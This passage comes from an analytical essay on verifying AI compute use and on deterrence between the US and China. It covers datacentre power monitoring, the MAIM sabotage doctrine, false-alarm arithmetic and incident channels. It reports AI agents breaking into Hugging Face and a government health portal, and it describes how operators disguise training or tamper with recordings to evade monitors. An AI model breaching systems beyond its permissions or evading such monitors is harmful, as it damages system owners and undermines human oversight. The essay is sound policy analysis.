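Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole site's power supply could detect this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data. Their most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of observation still exposed at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale trials, training an equally good model under this disguise took 93 to 267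 percent more computing.

False alarms limit how quickly inspectors could act. The five-minute test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which would mean about three a day at every site. Testing over a full day lowers the rate to 0.1 percent, or about one false alarm a day across a thousand sites, which inspectors could investigate. A more serious weakness is that all the power data came from a simulation. The meter also identifies training only by its rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off.

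*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, but from only one chip. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the chip's power supply and recorded the current during permitted work, so that a program could flag any other pattern. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within permitted work, typically within three seconds.

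The method needs access to the chip and a complete, untampered recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the monitor sounds almost constantly, so inspectors know something is wrong. If the operator has tampered with the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training. False alarms would also be a problem at large sites. The monitor gave one in 8.8 hours, and the same rate per chip at a site with 10,000 chips would mean more than 1,100 an hour.

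Both methods treat inference as permitted, which leaves a large gap. When an AI model writes code or designs an experiment for its developers, the chips are doing inference, and only the training runs it starts would look suspicious. A meter could show that a company's chips were doing only permitted work while they were helping to design its next model. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring inference critical to many kinds of agreement, but difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model in use.

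## Can ambiguous AI progress deter?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the best-known proposal for deterrence in AI, a regime it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation is supposed to stop it from trying. Pakistan's unassembled bomb was supposed to deter an Indian invasion, whereas under MAIM the unfinished capability is the target of the threat. Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta was in that position in the early 1980s, when India studied bombing it.

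General Beg thought that doubt about Pakistan's bomb would restrain India, because an invader could not be sure of escaping retaliation. Doubt has the opposite effect when a state fears what its rival's AI will become, because it makes waiting dangerous. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps expects a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities to cause more instability than the arrival of very powerful AI. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, because he thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety.

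### AI as the deterrent

If a state relies on its AI to deter an attack, as Pakistan relied on its bomb, the earlier condition still applies. The attacker's estimate of its expected loss, q × r × D, must exceed its gain.

The most immediate harm AI could threaten is a cyberattack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), many in industry and government regard Anthropic's model Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also mention missile defences and new kinds of drone, but worry more that a state with far better AI could invent and field weapons faster than anyone else.

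A threat to launch a cyberattack is easier to believe than a nuclear threat because a cyberattack would do less damage. In the earlier example of a border raid, the attacker stood to gain 2 units, and a nuclear threat failed because r was only 0.001. If the victim instead threatens to shut down part of the attacker's electricity grid, with q and r at 0.5 each and damage of 10, the expected loss is 2.5, just enough to deter the raid.

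To be deterred, however, the attacker must believe that the damage would be serious. If it expects damage of 1, its expected loss is 0.25 and it goes ahead with the raid. If it expects damage of 100, its expected loss is 25. Estimates of what an untried AI system could do to a defended grid might easily differ by a factor of 100. The yield of a South Asian bomb was also uncertain, but this hardly mattered because even the 2 to 4 kilotons of India's 1974 device would have devastated a city centre.

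A government can remove some of the doubt about its bombs by exploding one, and the others remain just as dangerous. A government that demonstrates a cyberattack loses more, because it shows the victim which flaws to repair. Some evidence of what AI can do has come from accidents rather than deliberate demonstrations. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These breaches show that AI agents can get into real systems, but they are little guide to how much lasting damage a hostile government could do with such agents.

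AI might survive an attack better than a bomb would. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and its owner can keep copies in so many places that the weights are almost impossible to destroy. The owner also needs chips to run the model, just as a bomb needs both a core and a trigger, so survival depends on keeping enough chips. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to go underground easily, but a single cyber operation should need far fewer chips than training the model did.

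Theft is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. A rival that copies a model's weights can use them to find and repair the weaknesses in its own networks, which lowers D. Copying also leaves the original model intact, whereas stealing a bomb core leaves its owner with one bomb fewer, so the model's owner may go on relying on a threat that no longer deters the rival.

How long deployment takes depends on the weapon. Software could be ready within hours if its operators had prepared in advance. But in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects many of the advantages of advanced AI to take years to become tangible, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make things.

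| Question | Unassembled fission bomb | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What harm does it threaten? | Destruction of a city | Cyberattacks now, perhaps new weapons later |
| Does the rival know how large the harm would be? | Roughly, from Hiroshima and later tests | No |
| Could a strike destroy it? | Yes, if the attacker found all the cores or all the triggers | It could destroy many of the chips but probably not every copy of the model |
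| What would theft do? | Leave the owner with fewer bombs | Give the rival the same model and a chance to prepare |
| How long before the owner could use it? | Hours to days, by Sundarji's estimate | Possibly hours for a cyberattack, years for new weapons |

The United States and China also need such a deterrent less than Pakistan did. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or defend itself perfectly against them. A state with a huge lead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Each country's nuclear weapons therefore already deter an invasion, and AI could add deterrence mainly against smaller attacks. The size of D matters most for those smaller attacks,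 and nobody knows how large it is.

### AI as the thing deterred

MAIM avoids the problem of D because it does not use AI as the threat. It works in four steps.

1. A state starts a project that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its rivals fear that it will either dominate them or lose control of the system.
2. The rivals detect the project by spying and by watching chips, data centres and the work of leading scientists.
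3. They sabotage it. They begin with covert methods and can escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and attacks on targets unrelated to AI.
4. Each state foresees all this and does not start such a project.

Hendrycks and Khoja say rivals would strike preemptively, though in the terms used for South Asia the attack would be preventive. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds two more examples, the sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea built a bomb anyway, so in at least one of these cases sabotage delayed the programme but didn't stop it.

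India considered attacking Kahuta but never did, a case that Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss. Indian leaders apparently believed that Pakistan was closer to a bomb than it was, which is the kind of alarm that is supposed to prompt sabotage under MAIM. If Pakistan's reported threat against Trombay held them back, Pakistan's ability to retaliate protected its programme. China and the United States can retaliate far more heavily than Pakistan could in 1983, which makes the upper steps of MAIM's escalation hard to believe.

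### Would the threat work?

In an earlier RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr found a basic flaw in the incentives. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well defy it.

This argument can be put in numbers. Let V be the value of completing the project, s the probability that sabotage stops it, and C whatever the state loses from sabotage beyond the project itself. The threat deters only if

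s × C > (1 − s) × V

If sabotage works four times in five, C has to be more than a quarter of V. The money already spent on data centres would count towards C, but MAIM assumes that V is enormous, perhaps permanent dominance over every other country, and a quarter of that is far more than the data centres cost. To make up the difference, the saboteur would have to threaten something close to war.

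*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing denial from punishment. Denial makes a state's AI project likely to fail, while punishment leaves the state worse off even if the project succeeds. MIRI doubts that sabotage could guarantee failure. Developers who discovered a corrupted training run could return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued, but more slowly. MIRI admits that a few games are thin evidence, but they suggest that sabotage could become a routine nuisance without deterring anyone.

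AI development also has far more physical targets than Pakistan's nuclear program, which had only a few sites. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI is still easy to disrupt, because most companies' security is poor and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

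Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state, because the fear of sabotage would make that state spend money on protection and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down. In making it, they concede much of the RAND argument about deterrence, though they do not believe a state would pursue dominance at any cost.

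Analysts also disagree about where the line would be. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which an attack is an unmistakable reason to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no people involved. MIRI objects that AI's contribution to research grows gradually. If a rival went by Anthropic's figure for how much of the company's research Claude leads, it would have to decide whether 40 or 90 percent was too much, and it could not check the figure.

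Hendrycks and Khoja consider some vagueness an advantage. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat. But if an adversary brought down the American power grid, Washington would at least notice the outage, whereas a rival might not know for months that a company had started an intelligence recursion.

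In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three premises hold. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

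### False alarms and missed advances

Even if sabotage would work, a government would have to know when to use it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks the United States and China would probably get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was close to superintelligence. Or it might watch the chips and miss a new training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had built for much less than American companies were spending.

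Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that the work is spread across many laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, because a government that learns how far its rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

An example with invented numbers shows how often an alarm would be false. Suppose Chinese officials check every quarter for signs that an American company has begun an intelligence recursion. The chance that one is under way in any quarter, the base rate, is 2 percent. The officials rely on an indicator such as a sudden change in the company's use of power and chips. It detects 90 percent of recursions, but it also goes off in 10 percent of the quarters without one.

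In 1,000 such quarters there would be 20 recursions, and the indicator would catch 18 of them. It would also go off in 98 of the other 980 quarters. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 0.16

About five alarms in six would be false, even though the indicator sounds quite accurate. The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions.

| Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
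|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 10% | 4% |
| 2% | 99% | 40% | 5% |

Nobody knows the true base rate, so two officials could see the same alarm and reasonably disagree about whether it was probably real. In the last row, officials make the indicator more sensitive because they are so afraid of missing a recursion. They miss almost none, but they have little reason to believe any single alarm.

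A government might still act on a one-in-six chance. Suppose an American superintelligence would do China 1,000 units of harm and sabotage has an even chance of preventing it. Acting on the alarm would then prevent 0.155 × 0.5 × 1,000, or about 78, units of harm on average. Covert sabotage that brings 50 units of harm through likely retaliation would be worthwhile, but a missile strike that brings 200 would not. If a second, independent indicator with the same error rates also went off, the chance of a real recursion would rise to 62 percent and the missile strike would be worthwhile too. A second indicator would add little if both depended on counting chips, because they would not be independent.

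On these numbers, a false alarm would usually lead to covert sabotage, which is much better than a missile strike. But the victim would have done nothing unusual, so it would see the attack as unprovoked. Even if the American company never started a recursion, the chance of at least one false alarm within three years would be 72 percent, assuming the quarters are independent. If each country watched the other in this way, the chance would be 92 percent.

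Arnold also describes a spiral in which each government fears that the other is about to attack its AI projects and decides to attack first. This resembles the race to assemble nuclear weapons in a crisis. But while the Indian or Pakistani government could have looked for guards and trucks at particular storage sites, signs of an intelligence recursion might look like ordinary work in a data centre.

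Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause an unjustified attack, but they argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. The South Asian record supports this argument, since India studied a raid on Kahuta without any doctrine of mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss their limits, inspect each other's data centres and escalate in small steps so that each has time to correct a mistake. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence.

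Inspections would reduce false alarms. In the table, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent raises the chance that an alarm is real from 16 to 65 percent. But *Superintelligence Strategy* says states would obtain inspections partly by threatening sabotage, and MIRI finds this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspections to detect. It could threaten something else, such as the rival's ordinary data centres, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have reason to resist.

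### Easy to see or hard to hit

MAIM's supporters and critics give almost opposite advice about protecting AI projects. Sabotage can deter only if each side can see and reach the other's projects, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore warn against protecting projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney says a government that favoured MAIM might, among other things, build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity.

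Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities so that nobody can expect to gain from attacking them. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, not on a standing threat to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Sundarji's "needles in haystacks" were an early version of the same idea.

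But resilience could make the remaining threats more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM-style deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Better hiding places would also worsen the false-alarm problem, because a rival that cannot find a project cannot confirm that it is harmless. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will seem worth a war. If he is wrong, a hidden project could frighten rivals more than a visible one.

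He also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan was a similar promise, and it required little trust because each could still retaliate if the other broke it. An AI version could start with the largest data centres, which satellites can find anyway. It would not protect hidden sites, and it would be hard to apply to cyberattacks because the victim might not be able to prove who was responsible.

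### Who could do what the Americans did in 1990?

In the Kashmir crisis, American attachés reassured each army about the other's forces, and Gates put pressure on Pakistan. The United States could do this because both sides let its officials in, and because it had satellites that they lacked and gave Pakistan military and economic aid.

Independent evaluators could take over some of the attachés' work if both countries allowed them to test unreleased models. Measuring a model's capabilities is harder than recognising a tank, and METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol even with OpenAI's help. Evaluators also could not pressure a government that ignored their findings.

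The American and Chinese governments could also talk directly. The Los Angeles Times traces such talks to a 2023 meeting between the two countries' leaders at Woodside, California. When officials met in Switzerland the next year to follow up, the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally viewed American proposals for restrictions as "a trap". Even so, the two governments agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

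After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government uses "AI".

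The incident channel was still mostly a plan in early October. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relies on the Russian broadcaster RT, neither government had explained what counted as an incident or which agency would use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

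Triolo's example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country. If sabotage under MAIM starts with covert cyberattacks, the victim could mistake an accidental break-in by a runaway agent for the first of them. A quick explanation through a channel for such cases might stop the victim from retaliating. But the explanation would come from the government under suspicion, whereas in 1990 it came from a third country whose attachés had gone to look.

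The channel would also do little to ease the fear that a rival is close to superintelligence, because neither government has promised to report its companies' progress. Trump said after the summit that the United States would not share its advances. And a channel helps only if people use it. India and Pakistan reportedly failed to use their military hotline during Brasstacks.

No country has the leverage over the United States and China that the United States had over India and Pakistan. A neutral country could host talks or send inspectors, but it could not threaten to cut off aid, and it would probably know less about either side's AI than the other side does. Outsiders could also make matters worse. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia has little hope of competing. If Russia did so covertly, the United States might blame China.

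### What carries over from South Asia

The works discussed here mostly draw on the Cold War, Iran or Taiwan, so applying the Indian and Pakistani record to AI requires inference. The lesson that carries over best is that governments act on their beliefs about a programme, even though those beliefs can be years behind or ahead of it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller makes the same point about AI, arguing that a government might attack first if it feared AI could disarm a nuclear power, even if AI never could.

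Pakistan's fear of a strike on Kahuta applies only partly to AI. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so neither has to go through a period like Pakistan's, when it had a nuclear programme worth attacking but no bomb to retaliate with. Nuclear weapons give data centres strong protection against missile attack but much weaker protection against covert sabotage, which seldom justifies nuclear retaliation.

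The catalytic strategy fails for this pair, because neither Washington nor Beijing has a more powerful patron to alarm.

Non-weaponized deterrence does not transfer easily to AI either, because AI has no clear equivalent of assembling a bomb. India and Pakistan could stop before putting a core and a trigger together, and everyone understood what the next step would be. An AI model that writes software for a bank may also be able to help design its successor. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in that collection, note that nuclear technology has distinctive facilities that inspectors can watch, while civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so checking one exposes the secrets of the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on technical standards that would make military AI recognisable. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips and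 their concentration in data centres. Like Perkovich's proposed halt to making bomb material, this would not deal with the stocks that countries already have.

Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would embolden a state as Kapur thinks the bomb emboldened Pakistan in Kashmir. A state with better AI might take more risks in cyberspace or over Taiwan if it expected its rival to hold back, but it would need to trust a capability that has never been used in a war.

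The lack of any known attack on a rival's AI data centres is equally hard to interpret. Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, decisive disadvantage. If so, China has had little reason to attack, and its restraint is little evidence of whether deterrence can protect AI projects. Similarly, Pakistan had no interest in a full-scale war, so the absence of one is little evidence that India's bomb deterred it.
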